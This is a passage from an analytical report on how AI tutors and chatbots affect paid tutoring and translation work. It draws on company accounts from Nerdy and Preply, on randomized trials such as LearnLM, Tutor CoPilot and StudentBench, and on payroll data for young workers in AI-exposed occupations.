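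The saving would still matter, because tutors are rarely paid for preparation. Suppose a tutor teaches 20 hours a week for $13 an hour after commission and spends 10 hours preparing. Her $260 covers 30 hours, or $8.67 an hour. If the software halves her preparation time, she earns $10.40 an hour, 20% more. Machine translation takes over work that clients used to pay for, but Lesson Insights takes over the tutor's unpaid work, so it is a complement as long as her students keep booking.

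Two things could reduce that gain. Every tutor on the site has the same tool, and many will use the spare time to offer more lessons. If the number of students doesn't grow as fast, prices will fall, much as they did for the Bangladeshi freelancers whose clients learned how fast AI had made them. The homework may also replace some lessons, since a student with good daily exercises might take one lesson a week instead of two.

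OpenAI reports that about 75% of active learners still use the summaries more than a year after starting, and that the feature has increased retention. The 75% figure is weak evidence of how many people the feature kept on the platform, because it presumably excludes learners who had stopped taking lessons by then. A randomized comparison of the number of lessons bought by learners with and without the feature would be a better measure.

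### Nerdy's shrinking membership

Nerdy, the American company that runs Varsity Tutors, charges families by the month for regular one-to-one lessons, mostly in school subjects. Its published accounts show that annual revenue rose from about $163 million in 2022 to $193 million in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, but has fallen since.

| Period | Revenue | Change from a year earlier | Members at end of period | Monthly revenue per member |
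|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $190.2 million | −2% | about 37,500 | about $301 |
| 2025 | $179.0 million | −6% | 33,200 | $364 |
| April to June 2026 | $43.3 million | −4% | 29,100 | $366 |
| July to September 2026 | $33.2 million | −10% | – | – |

The 2025 figures come from Nerdy's letter to shareholders, and the 2024 membership figures are calculated from the growth rates it reports. The second-quarter revenue comes from Nerdy (2026), the membership from Wallace (2026), *Nerdy Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*, and the third-quarter revenue from Edgeman (2026), *Nerdy (NYSE:NRDY) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.68 EPS*.

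Nerdy's revenue grew by 3.2% a year from 2022 to 2025, but shrank by 3.8% a year from 2023 to 2025. Either way, it did far better than Chegg's homework business, which lost 43% of its revenue in 2025 alone. Both companies sold academic help to American students who could use the same free chatbots. The comparison is loose, because Chegg also depended on Google for customers and a Nerdy membership costs about 30 times as much as a Chegg subscription.

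Revenue fell by $11.2 million in 2025. The end of a single state-funded program accounted for $7.4 million of that, so most of the decline had little to do with families leaving. Sales to schools and other institutions also fell, while revenue from memberships rose by 2%.

That small rise came from fewer members paying more. During 2025 the number of members fell by about 12%, while revenue per member rose by 21% because Nerdy raised its prices and sold more frequent lessons. Nerdy (2025) blamed "operational challenges" for most of the fall in membership up to September, and its later letter to shareholders describes a deliberate move toward higher-priced memberships. Neither explanation mentions AI, but higher prices drive away the families least willing to pay, who are probably also the most willing to try a chatbot.

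The 10% fall in Nerdy's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is probably less serious than it looks, because Nerdy announced in August that it was closing its schools business and leaving First Tutors, a small British tutoring company. Revenue was $3.8 million lower than in the same quarter a year earlier, when institutions brought in $3.7 million. Sales to families were roughly flat if schools paid nothing in the third quarter of 2026, but fell if some school contracts were still running.

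Quartr's *Nerdy (NRDY) Q4 2025 earnings summary* reports that Nerdy, whose tutors are contractors, had 9,100 active tutors in the last quarter of 2025, down 15% from 10,700 a year earlier. Nerdy's revenue minus its gross profit, excluding a one-time charge, gives the direct cost of providing lessons. This is a rough upper limit on what tutors earned, because it also includes some software costs.

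Late 2024: $16.1 million ÷ 10,700 tutors ÷ 3 months = $502 a month

Late 2025: $16.3 million ÷ 9,100 tutors ÷ 3 months = $597 a month

The average Nerdy tutor therefore earned at most about $600 a month, in one of the company's busier quarters. Total tutor pay was about the same in both years, but fewer tutors shared it. Nerdy raised tutors' pay and bonuses in 2025 to keep customers from leaving, which may explain part of the increase per tutor. By the second quarter of 2026, it attributed part of its profit margin improvement to lower tutor costs, so total tutor pay may have started to fall.

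AI seems to have replaced Nerdy's office workers faster than its tutors. Its headcount fell by 22% in 2025, which Nerdy attributes to automating the work of matching students with tutors, finding substitutes, scheduling and customer service. By June 2026 headcount was 34% lower than a year before. Spending on AI rose from $400,000 to $2 million a quarter over the same year. Nerdy was losing money and had to cut costs, so some of those jobs would have been cut even without AI. Still, the pattern is the reverse of Duolingo's, where contractors lost work and the number of employees grew.

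### Pandemic, prices, school budgets and the Chinese ban

LanguaTalk, a smaller marketplace for language lessons, has told its tutors that AI is probably not to blame for their lost bookings. In *Will AI affect tutors and their bookings?*, a co-founder writes that sign-ups have been slightly lower since mid-2023 than in the year before. He blames larger competitors that pay to appear at the top of Google, the cost of living, and tutors who have raised their prices. LanguaTalk's own AI conversation product, Langua, launched in 2024, so it cannot have caused a decline that began a year earlier.

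The timing rules out Langua as a cause but not other AI tools, since ChatGPT had been available for about half a year by mid-2023 and GPT-4 for a few months. The co-founder accepts that AI may be having some effect, but he sells both tutoring and Langua, so he has a reason to reassure tutors about Langua. He also reports that LanguaTalk's tutors gave a record number of lessons one October after Langua's launch. Lessons, which are how tutors earn their money, can increase while sign-ups fall if existing students stay longer.

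He suggests that tutors who charge more than $25 or $30 consider a cut, since charging 20% less can sometimes bring in more money. But a cut can also leave a tutor working longer for the same income. A tutor who gives 20 lessons at $30 earns $600, and at $24 she needs 25 lessons to earn the same.

Inflation can also speed up substitution. When rent rises, a tutor raises her price just as her students have less to spend, while free chatbots stay free, so the price gap widens. A student who then gives up lessons would name cost as the reason, even if she would have kept paying if chatbots didn't exist.

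In language lessons, the effects of AI are harder to separate from the end of the pandemic boom than they are in school tutoring. Sacra estimates that Preply's revenue quadrupled in 2020 and grew by 39% in 2021, which implies about $9 million in 2019, $36 million in 2020 and $50 million in 2021. After such fast growth, Preply could expect to lose some of its new customers once they could travel and meet people again. Nerdy, by contrast, kept growing in 2022 and 2023, after American schools had reopened.

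School budgets explain much of Nerdy's difficulty selling to institutions. Congress gave American schools about $190 billion in pandemic relief, some of which paid for tutoring, and districts had to commit the last of it by September 2024. The value of Nerdy's new school contracts fell 20% from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2025 and 11% in the fourth. The company blames delays in federal and state funding. A district that has lost its tutoring money could buy AI software instead, in which case the loss of funding would have determined when the substitution happened.

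Chinese tutoring companies can't be used to measure AI's effect without accounting for a much bigger shock from regulation. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects for children in the nine years of compulsory education. It also stopped companies from using teachers who live abroad to teach these children. New Oriental, one of the largest companies, dismissed 60,000 people that year, according to its founder, Yu Minhong. VIPKid, which had tens of thousands of North Americans teaching English to Chinese children by video, stopped selling those lessons in China.

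A chart of Chinese tutoring revenue from 2020 to 2023 would therefore show a collapse that chatbots did not cause, and any growth since then starts from a very low base. The ban may also have hurt tutors outside China. VIPKid's teachers already knew how to teach online, and many could sign up with other marketplaces, which would have increased competition for students a year before ChatGPT.

A marketplace with many subjects could separate these causes better than any of the companies has done publicly, for example by comparing Spanish conversation lessons with piano lessons before and after November 2022. Inflation and the end of lockdowns should have affected both, but chatbots can replace much less of a piano lesson. Preply is poorly suited to this comparison because about 95% of its revenue came from languages when Sacra profiled it.

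### Why learners might keep paying a person

Companies that sell tutoring give several plausible reasons why AI won't replace it soon, but most of the evidence for these reasons comes from the companies themselves.

In a study Preply conducted with Leanlab Education (Preply, 2026), learners who had switched to Preply from the leading self-study language app reported stronger motivation and said they were more likely to reach their goals. The study left out learners who stayed with the app, including those it motivates best. A fairer comparison would also include people who left a tutor for an app. Duolingo's growth shows that software keeps many people practicing, although daily practice does not necessarily teach them to speak.

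A booked lesson with a human tutor creates accountability that a chatbot doesn't, because the learner knows that someone is waiting and will notice if she stops coming. After Nerdy began paying tutors more, its students started lessons sooner, changed tutors less often and stayed longer, which suggests that families are partly paying for a steady relationship with one person. But Nerdy changed its prices and software in the same year, so it can't attribute the improvement to the tutors alone.

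In an internal study from 2025, 96% of Preply's learners said that human connection and real conversation were essential to their progress. This was almost certain to be the result, because they were already paying for a human tutor. In another survey by Preply (2026), nearly half of learners had trouble applying what they had learned to real life. Preply's German announcement (2026) describes the sample as more than 5,000 working people in nine countries, a broader group than its own customers. The result supports speaking practice, but it doesn't show that the other speaker has to be a person. Of the reasons to hire a human tutor, live conversation is the one AI has weakened most since 2023, because chatbots can now hold a spoken conversation in real time.

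Chuck Cohn, Nerdy's chief executive, wrote to shareholders that any parent would choose a human tutor over AI for their child. His evidence was the habits of investors and analysts he meets, who are much richer than most parents. Parents who prefer a human tutor also may not be willing or able to pay for one. Nerdy's members paid an average of $364 a month at the end of 2025, and its 33,200 members equal about one for every 1,500 of the 50 million American students Cohn counts. The other families pay someone else, get help for free or do without, and Nerdy's accounts can't show how many of them now use a chatbot.

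For young children, parents' trust is still the most convincing of these reasons. The parent pays, can't easily judge whether an app is teaching well, and may want an adult to supervise. This reason applies much less to Preply, because adult language learners decide for themselves.

How companies spend money is better evidence than their surveys. On 1 December 2026, Xpeak Lab's *Hiring Online English Tutor (Remote, Independent Contractor)* (2026) advertised for tutors to teach live one-to-one English lessons, with AI preparing the lessons and summarizing them afterward. The company markets itself as an AI platform and could sell software alone, but it still sees a reason to pay human teachers. This is only one advertisement, and advertising for contractors commits the company to very little. The next section covers independent trials of what students learn, which are a stronger test.

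### Conversation practice at almost no cost

AI conversation apps compete with tutors mainly on price. At $20 an hour, a weekly one-hour lesson costs about $87 a month. Many chatbot subscriptions cost about $20 a month, and the free versions can also hold a conversation. SpeakEasy's *Learn English with AI* (2026), a press release from a Dutch company, offers 20 free prompts that turn ordinary chatbots into English-speaking tutors for adults. The release gives no evidence that the prompts work, but it shows how little a competitor now needs to build. Duolingo's Video Call is another rival, and LanguaTalk says Langua attracts thousands of new users every month.

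Much of this practice is new demand, because few of these learners would have paid a tutor for it. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day practices about 7.5 hours a month, which would cost $150 with a tutor who charges $20 an hour. LanguaTalk reports that some Langua users go on to book a tutor, either alongside the app or instead of it, so cheap practice may also bring in customers who were too shy to start with a person. Neither LanguaTalk nor Preply reports how many learners move from tutors to apps or from apps to tutors.

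The tutors most at risk are probably those who sell informal conversation to adults. Cambly, which sells subscriptions to live sessions with English speakers, paid tutors a fixed $10.20 an hour for adult learners when Sacra profiled it. The work needs little preparation, no school syllabus and no parent's approval, and a voice chatbot offers something very similar. Low pay protects these tutors less than it protects Kenyan freelancers, because the freelancers' clients compare a low-paid worker with the cost of setting up and checking a machine, while a language learner has nothing to set up.

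A loss of tutoring work to AI could go unnoticed for a long time. A student who cuts back from two lessons a week to one and talks to an AI in between still counts toward the marketplace's retention. Her tutor earns half as much from her but is still counted among the site's 150,000 tutors.

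## Trials of AI tutors with and against human tutors

Trials can test whether students would learn as much from an AI as from a human tutor, by assigning students or tutors at random and comparing the results. Tutoring companies' accounts show whether people keep paying tutors, but they don't measure learning. Many trials keep a person in the session alongside the AI, so they also give some idea of how many tutors a school would still need and how skilled those tutors would have to be.

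### LearnLM in UK classrooms

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports the trial that came closest to comparing AI and human tutors directly. It took place in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 who already used Eedi, an online mathematics platform, in class. LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training for teaching.

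Eedi's units consist of a few multiple-choice questions, and each wrong option corresponds to a common misconception. During the trial, a student who missed the first question of a unit got help right away. The researchers randomized that help in two steps:

1. They assigned 91 students to receive a short pre-written hint and 74 to receive a text chat with a tutor.
2. Each time one of the 74 needed help, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM working under a human tutor.

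The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, tutored students themselves and supervised LearnLM. In a LearnLM session, the model drafted every message, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw it. Tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting those where they changed only a character or two, usually to delete an emoji. They found five factual errors. The most common reason for an edit was pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had understood.

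| Students who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The rates are adjusted for each student's performance before the trial. On the question they had just missed, students in both kinds of chat did about equally well, and far better than students given the hint. The last row shows whether the help carried over to a new topic, where students tutored by LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points ahead of those tutored by humans.

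### How certain the 5.5 points are

Given the data and the researchers' statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between 1.4 points in favor of human tutors alone and 12.4 points in favor of LearnLM. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM's help was better at 93.6%.

The interval is wide because the comparison rests on 376 human sessions and 328 LearnLM sessions. With unadjusted success rates of 61.7% and 66.8%, the usual formula gives nearly the same margin:

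1.96 × √(0.617 × 0.383 ÷ 376 + 0.668 × 0.332 ÷ 328) = 0.071, or about 7 points

A gap of 5.5 points would need roughly 1,100 sessions, instead of 704, before the interval excluded zero.

Another weakness is that the last row counts only students who started the next unit on the same day, which happened after 75% of human sessions (376 of 504) and 70% of LearnLM sessions (328 of 467). The difference may be chance, or LearnLM's questioning may have left slower students without time to continue. If enough additional LearnLM students had continued to match the human rate, and all of them had answered wrongly, LearnLM's unadjusted success rate would drop from 67% to 63%, against 62% for human tutors. The safest reading is that supervised LearnLM did at least about as well as teachers working alone.

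Eedi's *AI in Education #7* suggests why LearnLM might have done better than the human tutors. LearnLM was instructed to ask questions that led students to find their own mistakes, while the human tutors tended to spot the misconception and fix it quickly. One tutor said the AI gave the feedback she would give if she had more time. A private tutor who spends an hour with one pupil has more time, and the trial also limited tutors to typing, so it may understate what human tutors can do in a paid lesson.

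Eedi and Google DeepMind have since started a larger trial. Eedi's *Launched* describes 1,525 students in ten schools, split into four groups, with a standardized test after 12 weeks. One group has a human tutor without AI, and two have AI tutors, only one of which has access to the student's past answers and misconceptions. Twelve weeks may still be too short to show a benefit, since an earlier trial of the whole Eedi platform showed none at six months but a clear one at twelve.

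### Fewer tutors for the same students

The effect on tutors' jobs depends most on how many students one supervisor can handle. The LearnLM trial could not measure this because tutors switched between the two roles during the same class. But 14 of the 17 tutors chose "supporting multiple students at the same time" as LearnLM's most useful feature, and in an informal test afterward they handled more conversations at once.

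Suppose a tutor takes 40 seconds to write a message and 10 seconds to check a draft, and rewrites the 25.6% of drafts that she doesn't approve. These times are invented. Each message then takes her about 20 seconds on average:

10 + 0.256 × 40 = 20.2

The tutor can handle twice as many students, so a school could employ half as many tutors or offer chats to students who now get only a hint. Checking then becomes the bottleneck, so even if every draft were perfect, she could handle only four times as many students as before.

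Eedi wants to remove this limit by letting the AI run alone and alerting a person when a conversation goes off track. But *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) takes the share of drafts that tutors changed as a sign that even a specially trained model may need human oversight to judge what a student needs. The edits support both views. LearnLM almost never got the mathematics wrong, but tutors in the trial described students who became frustrated with its questions and lost interest. A few of the tutors worried about their own future.

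### Tutor CoPilot and less experienced tutors

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial in which AI advised tutors, who still wrote to students themselves. The researchers worked with FEV Tutor, a company that sold text-based mathematics tutoring to American schools. When a student made a mistake, the tutor could press a button and get three suggested replies, each based on a strategy that experienced teachers use. The tutor could edit them, ask for new ones or ignore them.

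Wang and colleagues randomly assigned tutors to have the tool or not. Of the 783 who taught in the trial, 388 had it and 395 did not. Their 1,013 students, in grades 3 to 6, attended schools serving many low-income families in a southern district. Over seven weeks in spring 2024, students whose tutor had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short end-of-lesson test that let them move on. For students of lower-rated tutors, the increase was up to 9 points. Tutors with the tool asked more probing questions and gave less empty praise.

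The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year, compared with at least $4,800 per teacher for a conventional coaching program. It complements the tutors who use it, but it helps weak tutors most, narrowing the gap with good ones. A company could respond by hiring less experienced people at lower pay. Hui and colleagues suggested something similar for Upwork, where freelancers with the best reputations lost the most.

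The evidence that the tool can substitute for a tutor's skill is weak, however. Students moved between tutors with and without it, so Wang and colleagues could not directly measure its effect on year-end tests. They roughly estimate that a full year of use raises scores by 0.024 standard deviations. Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, cite a review in which tutoring by certified teachers raised achievement by 0.59 standard deviations and tutoring by non-professionals by 0.21. By these figures, a year with the tool would close about 6% of the gap between the two groups of tutors (0.024 ÷ 0.38).

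Tutors also clicked on it only about once per session. Tutors with access to it received extra training, which might explain part of the gain, though Wang and colleagues think the training's effect was small.

A later trial, *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026), extends the idea to students who tutor other students. It randomized 1,030 peer tutors in short courses for the SAT, a US college admission test. Tutors who got automated feedback more often prompted learners to explain themselves, and learners reasoned aloud more, but tutors still did as much of the talking. If software can improve peer tutors, it makes them stronger competitors to paid tutors.

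FEV Tutor closed in January 2025 because of financial challenges, according to a notice from Charles County Public Schools, one of its customers. A tool had made its tutors more effective at almost no cost, but the company still lacked the money to pay them.

### Dividing the work between people and software

Other researchers have software teach while one person looks after several students. Gurung and colleagues studied 635 students in grades 5 to 8 at one American school. In the fall, the students practiced math with IXL, software that chooses questions to suit each student. In the spring, university students joined by video as tutors twice a week for about 30 minutes of practice. Each tutor for the lower half of the class checked on four students without waiting to be asked, while a single tutor answered requests from about ten students in the upper half.

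Compared with the fall, students near the middle of the class spent 25% more time on the work, became proficient in 36% more skills and made 61% more progress on a standardized test. But every student got human help in the spring, so another change between the terms could explain part of the gain. Students far below the middle seemed to benefit more from a tutor who came to them, although that result fell just short of statistical significance.

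Gurung and colleagues also describe a year-long randomized trial by Bhatt and colleagues. Each tutor had four students and taught two in person while the other two used software, with the pairs swapping on alternate days. This cost 30% less than continuous tutoring and raised state test scores by 0.23 standard deviations, close to the 0.26 an earlier trial found for continuous tutoring.

In a third arrangement, human tutors supported children's use of an AI tutor but did not teach. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized trials of an AI reading tutor in American elementary schools. Some children used it on their own, and others had a tutor in the room who checked in with them, encouraged them and fixed technical problems. Nearly half of the children on their own never used the software, although the schools had set aside time for it. On average,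 children on their own used it for two to five minutes a week, while its provider recommended 30. The tutors raised this by one minute a week in one district and about four in the other, which was too little to improve reading scores.

These arrangements would need very different numbers of tutors for a session with 20 students:

| Arrangement | Tutors for 20 students | What the tutor does |
|---|---|---|
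| One-to-one lessons | 20 | Teaches |
| Bhatt and colleagues | 5 | Teaches two students while two use software |
| Gurung and colleagues | 3.5 | Helps with software practice |
| Robinson and colleagues | 4 to 10 | Keeps children working |
| AI alone | 0 | – |

The 3.5 assumes ten students in each half of the class (10 ÷ 4 + 1). In the first three rows, the tutor still needs to know the subject. Robinson and colleagues' tutors did not need to, and in one district they were middle-school students. The task model predicts lower pay when tutors don't need to know the subject. Keeping a class of seven-year-olds working also takes skill, but schools already employ people who have it.

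Where students have no tutors, AI adds teaching without displacing anyone. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations in a randomized trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone, whose teachers were asked to use Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that AI tools designed by students' own instructors raised scores on supervised exams in a trial with 7,200 students. In both trials, the teacher decided how to use the AI.

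### AI tutors without supervision

In August 2026, Education Week (2026) wrote that there was still little research on AI tutoring without a person overseeing it. A month later, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the company Handshake AI, directly compared AI tutors with human ones. Its 2,383 participants were mostly college-age, recruited through Handshake's platform and paid to take part. Each took a practice test for the GRE, an American graduate admission exam, spent an hour with an AI tutor by typed chat, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, and then took a second test.

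Students with an AI tutor improved by about 6.2 points more than those who watched videos and by 0.58 points less than those with a human tutor. The 90% interval for the gap between AI and human tutors runs from −2.18 to +1.03 points. Northcutt and colleagues count the two as equivalent because the whole interval lies within 4.09 points of zero. That margin is generous. An hour with a human tutor raised scores by about 6.7 points more than the videos did, so an AI tutor could lose more than half of that benefit and still count as equivalent. Even at the lower end of the actual interval, though, the AI tutor kept about two thirds of the benefit. The result held for the mathematics section alone but not for the verbal one.

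The price difference is enormous. An hour with Gemma 4 31B, the cheapest of the AI tutors, cost 6.7 cents, against $75 for a human, a rate that one tutoring company published. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that Gemma cost 918 times less per point gained, $0.0052 against $4.81. Dividing cost by cost per point recovers the average gains:

Human tutor: $75 ÷ $4.81 = 15.6 points

Gemma: $0.067 ÷ $0.0052 = 12.9 points

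If the human tutor's hour added 6.7 points, students who watched videos must have gained about 9, probably from reviewing their mistakes and knowing the format. Gemma's hour then added about 4 points, or 60% as much as the human tutor's. This comparison is rough because it ignores differences in students' starting scores, but it suggests that "equivalent" does not mean equally good. Many students would still choose Gemma because its price was less than a thousandth of the human tutor's.

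The second test came right after the lesson, so the study did not measure how much the students remembered a month later. It also shows little about motivation, because the participants were paid and the researchers excluded people who made little effort. The young readers in Robinson and colleagues' study had no such incentive, and about half never opened the program.

Ordinary chatbots can also do the work for the student. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a new topic and write an essay, and let half of them use AI. On tests taken without AI, the group allowed to use it for the essay scored 7.2 points higher immediately afterward and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who asked the AI to explain things and faded for the few who had it write the essay.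 A tutor who refuses to write the essay therefore helps the student, even if the student would rather she wrote it.

Trials in language learning are closer to Preply's business, but they have not yet compared AI with paid tutors. *Generative AI and Oral Proficiency* (Mousazadeh, 2026) followed 380 Iranian learners of English. Half practiced speaking with ChatGPT for three half-hour sessions a week, and the other half practiced in pairs. After eight weeks the ChatGPT group had made modestly larger gains in an oral interview, though a professional tutor should be harder to beat than a fellow learner.

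*What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI* (2026) found that conversations with a human partner had three times as many turns as those with an AI, 66.5 against 22.2. Learners said more per turn with the AI, 18 words against 12. Multiplying turns by words per turn and dividing by the length of the conversation suggests that learners spoke about 60% more words per minute with a person. A learner could make up for that with longer AI sessions, which cost nothing extra, but she also needs to practice quick back-and-forth.

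### Bray's programming tutors

*A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI* (Bray, 2024) describes an American business-school course in which ChatGPT replaced human tutors. Bray hired four tutors in 2022 to help his students with the programming language R. In 2023 he hired none, because he wanted students to practice asking ChatGPT, and he reports no complaints. Visits to his own office hours fell from about six a week to three a quarter, a drop of about 95% over a ten-week quarter.

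He explains that students had waited for an appointment, then for their turn on a video call, and then for the tutor to find the error in their code while other students watched. ChatGPT answered at once and in private. In a survey, 59% of students in his elective class and 41% in his compulsory class gave ChatGPT the top score as an R tutor.

However, the tutors had mainly helped with lab assignments, which ChatGPT could complete by itself. Students spent four to five hours on each lab in 2022 but only about one hour in 2023, and many said they had finished without understanding what they had done. Part of the lost demand was therefore demand for answers, as at Chegg. Bray responded by building AI homework that guides students through problems. In a randomized comparison with ordinary problem sets, it raised quiz scores by 0.16 points out of 4 in the elective class but had no clear effect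 in the compulsory one.

This is one teacher's account, and programming suits chatbots unusually well because students can run the code to see whether it works. Still, demand for the tutors vanished and four people lost a source of part-time work, even though Bray's elective class grew from 21 students to 162 in less than three years.

### Test scores and what families buy

None of these trials tested the decision a family makes when choosing a tutor. Students in the LearnLM trial did not choose their tutor or pay for the help, and they chatted during school lessons with a teacher nearby. They knew that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same whether or not the tutor did, and LearnLM was instructed not to reveal that it was a bot. The trial therefore cannot show how students or parents would react to a tutor they knew was an AI. Live tutoring companies have kept most of their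 revenue while free chatbots improved, which suggests that some buyers care about more than whether a student gets the next test question right.

A better test would offer families both kinds of tutor at realistic prices, tell them which is which, and record who is still paying after six months. Schools may adopt AI tutors sooner than families. A district buys tutoring for hundreds of students at a time, has to justify the cost, and can insist on evidence from trials. If supervised AI gets similar results with half the tutors, a district with a shrinking budget has a strong reason to choose it, even if most parents would prefer a person.

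## Whether these markets predict what happens to other jobs

Whether other workers can expect the losses that translators and homework experts suffered depends on why their work was so easy to replace. One explanation is that chatbots could write fluent text before they could manage a long project, so trades that sell text lost work first, and each improvement in the models exposes more trades to replacement. On this view, other jobs will go through the same stages as translation, in which machines produced the first draft, people corrected it for less money (post-editing), and some buyers then stopped paying for correction. An analyst who now spends the day checking AI drafts would be at about the stage translators had reached when post-editing spread.

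These markets may instead be a poor guide to other jobs, because the work has unusual features that a job like nursing lacks. A client sends text and gets text back, so nothing else in the business has to change when a machine does the job. Many buyers accept flaws because they only want the gist of a document or a passing mark. The work can be done remotely. Most of the workers are freelancers, so buyers can stop ordering at any time.

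Comparing the language and teaching trades with each other partly supports the second explanation.

| Work | Text in, text out | Buyers tolerate mistakes | Basis of pay | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework answers | Yes | Often | Per answer | Chegg closed its expert operation |
| General business translation | Yes | Often | Per word | Freelancers lost orders, and post-editing pays less |
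| Live tutoring | No, conversation | Varies | Per lesson or hour | Nerdy's revenue fell 6% in 2025 |
| Court and hospital interpreting | No, live speech | Rarely | Hourly or salaried | Legal rules still favor qualified people |

Homework answers fit the description of easy work best, and the market for them collapsed fastest. But the features in that description tend to occur together, so four trades are not enough to show which one matters most. Other work can also acquire these features. Chatbots can now hold a spoken conversation, and a company that outsources its customer emails has turned an office job into a series of orders that it can later give to software.

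### What exposure rankings predicted

In July 2025, a Microsoft ranking of the occupations where AI is most applicable drew wide attention. Interpreters and translators came first, followed by historians and passenger attendants (Fortune, 2025).

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, built the ranking from what people did with a chatbot. They took about 100,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. GPT-4o matched each one to the 332 broad work activities in O\*NET, such as responding to customer inquiries. It did this separately for what the user wanted and for what the chatbot did. An activity that made up less than 0.05% of use counted as zero. Each of the others added to an occupation's score:

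contribution = weight of the activity in the job × share of conversations where the chatbot completed the task × share where it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity

For example, an activity that makes up 60% of a job, with a completion rate of 85% and a scope share of 60%, adds 0.31 (0.6 × 0.85 × 0.6). The final score averages the results for users' goals and the chatbot's actions.

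Entrepreneur's *Here Are the 10 Jobs AI Is Most Likely to Automate* lists a score of 0.49 for interpreters and translators. This does not mean that AI can do 49% of the job. The scores depend heavily on the 0.05% threshold, so they are better for comparing occupations than for measuring any one of them. The word "automate" is the magazine's, and Tomlinson and colleagues warn against predicting job losses from the scores. They cite cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers. The number of tellers still rose, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them.

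The ranking was right about translators, but it poorly separates the occupations that lost work from those that did not. Interpreters get the same score as translators because O\*NET treats them as one occupation, though software has replaced much less of their work. Passenger attendants rank third, even though a chatbot cannot do physical parts of their job such as helping people off a plane. College teachers average 0.31, above computer occupations at 0.29, but Fortune wrote that schools were unlikely to adopt AI teachers en masse.

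The group of teachers and instructors that includes tutors averages 0.23, well below the 0.38 for the group that includes translators. That fits the steadier revenue of live tutoring companies. But Chegg's experts, who explained solutions to students, would probably fall into the same group as tutors, and their work disappeared. The score covers the activity of explaining something to a student but leaves out whether the student pays for a written answer or an hour of someone's time, which seems to have mattered more.

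Exposure has also been a weak guide to job losses across the whole economy. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, matched Microsoft's scores to official data for 2019 to 2024. Occupations with high scores gained jobs and their wages rose, while the number of employed interpreters and translators fell by 9%, mostly before ChatGPT was released. The comparison provides little evidence about the effects of chatbots, because they were available for only the last two of the five years.

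An older forecast did better. In 2017, Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs had a high risk of automation. Broady and colleagues found weaker employment in the occupations that the forecast had rated as high or moderate risk than in those it had rated low. Frey and Osborne had expected creative and social work to be hard to automate, but Broady and colleagues argue that AI has since made both easier to automate, which supports the view that translators were affected early.

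### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed evidence on ordinary employees comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, sorted into five groups by their occupation's exposure to AI, as scored by Eloundou and colleagues.

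They found no widespread job loss. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But for workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

Young people in exposed occupations held 19% fewer jobs than they would have if they had kept pace with others their age. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

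The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, while departures from exposed jobs did not rise. Google Translate seems to have affected American translators' jobs in the same way. The declines were also largest in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do whole tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to complement their own work. This makes AI a more plausible cause, because a general slump in office hiring probably would not follow that pattern.

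AI may still account for much less than the 19%. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, and graduates may have fared badly for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. In a regression comparing the most and least exposed groups, the gap for young workers was about 18 percentage points. It shrank to about 9 when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation. They treat the two figures as the ends of a range because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so controlling for degrees may also remove some of AI's effect.

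The pandemic also distorted the trend. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30, so the first 13 points of the fall only reversed the earlier rise. Accounting for interest rates barely changed the estimate, unlike in the unemployment records that Frank and colleagues studied.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also much larger in the payroll data from ADP's clients, at 13 points, than in the Census Bureau's national household survey, where it was about 2 points and not distinguishable from zero. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration.

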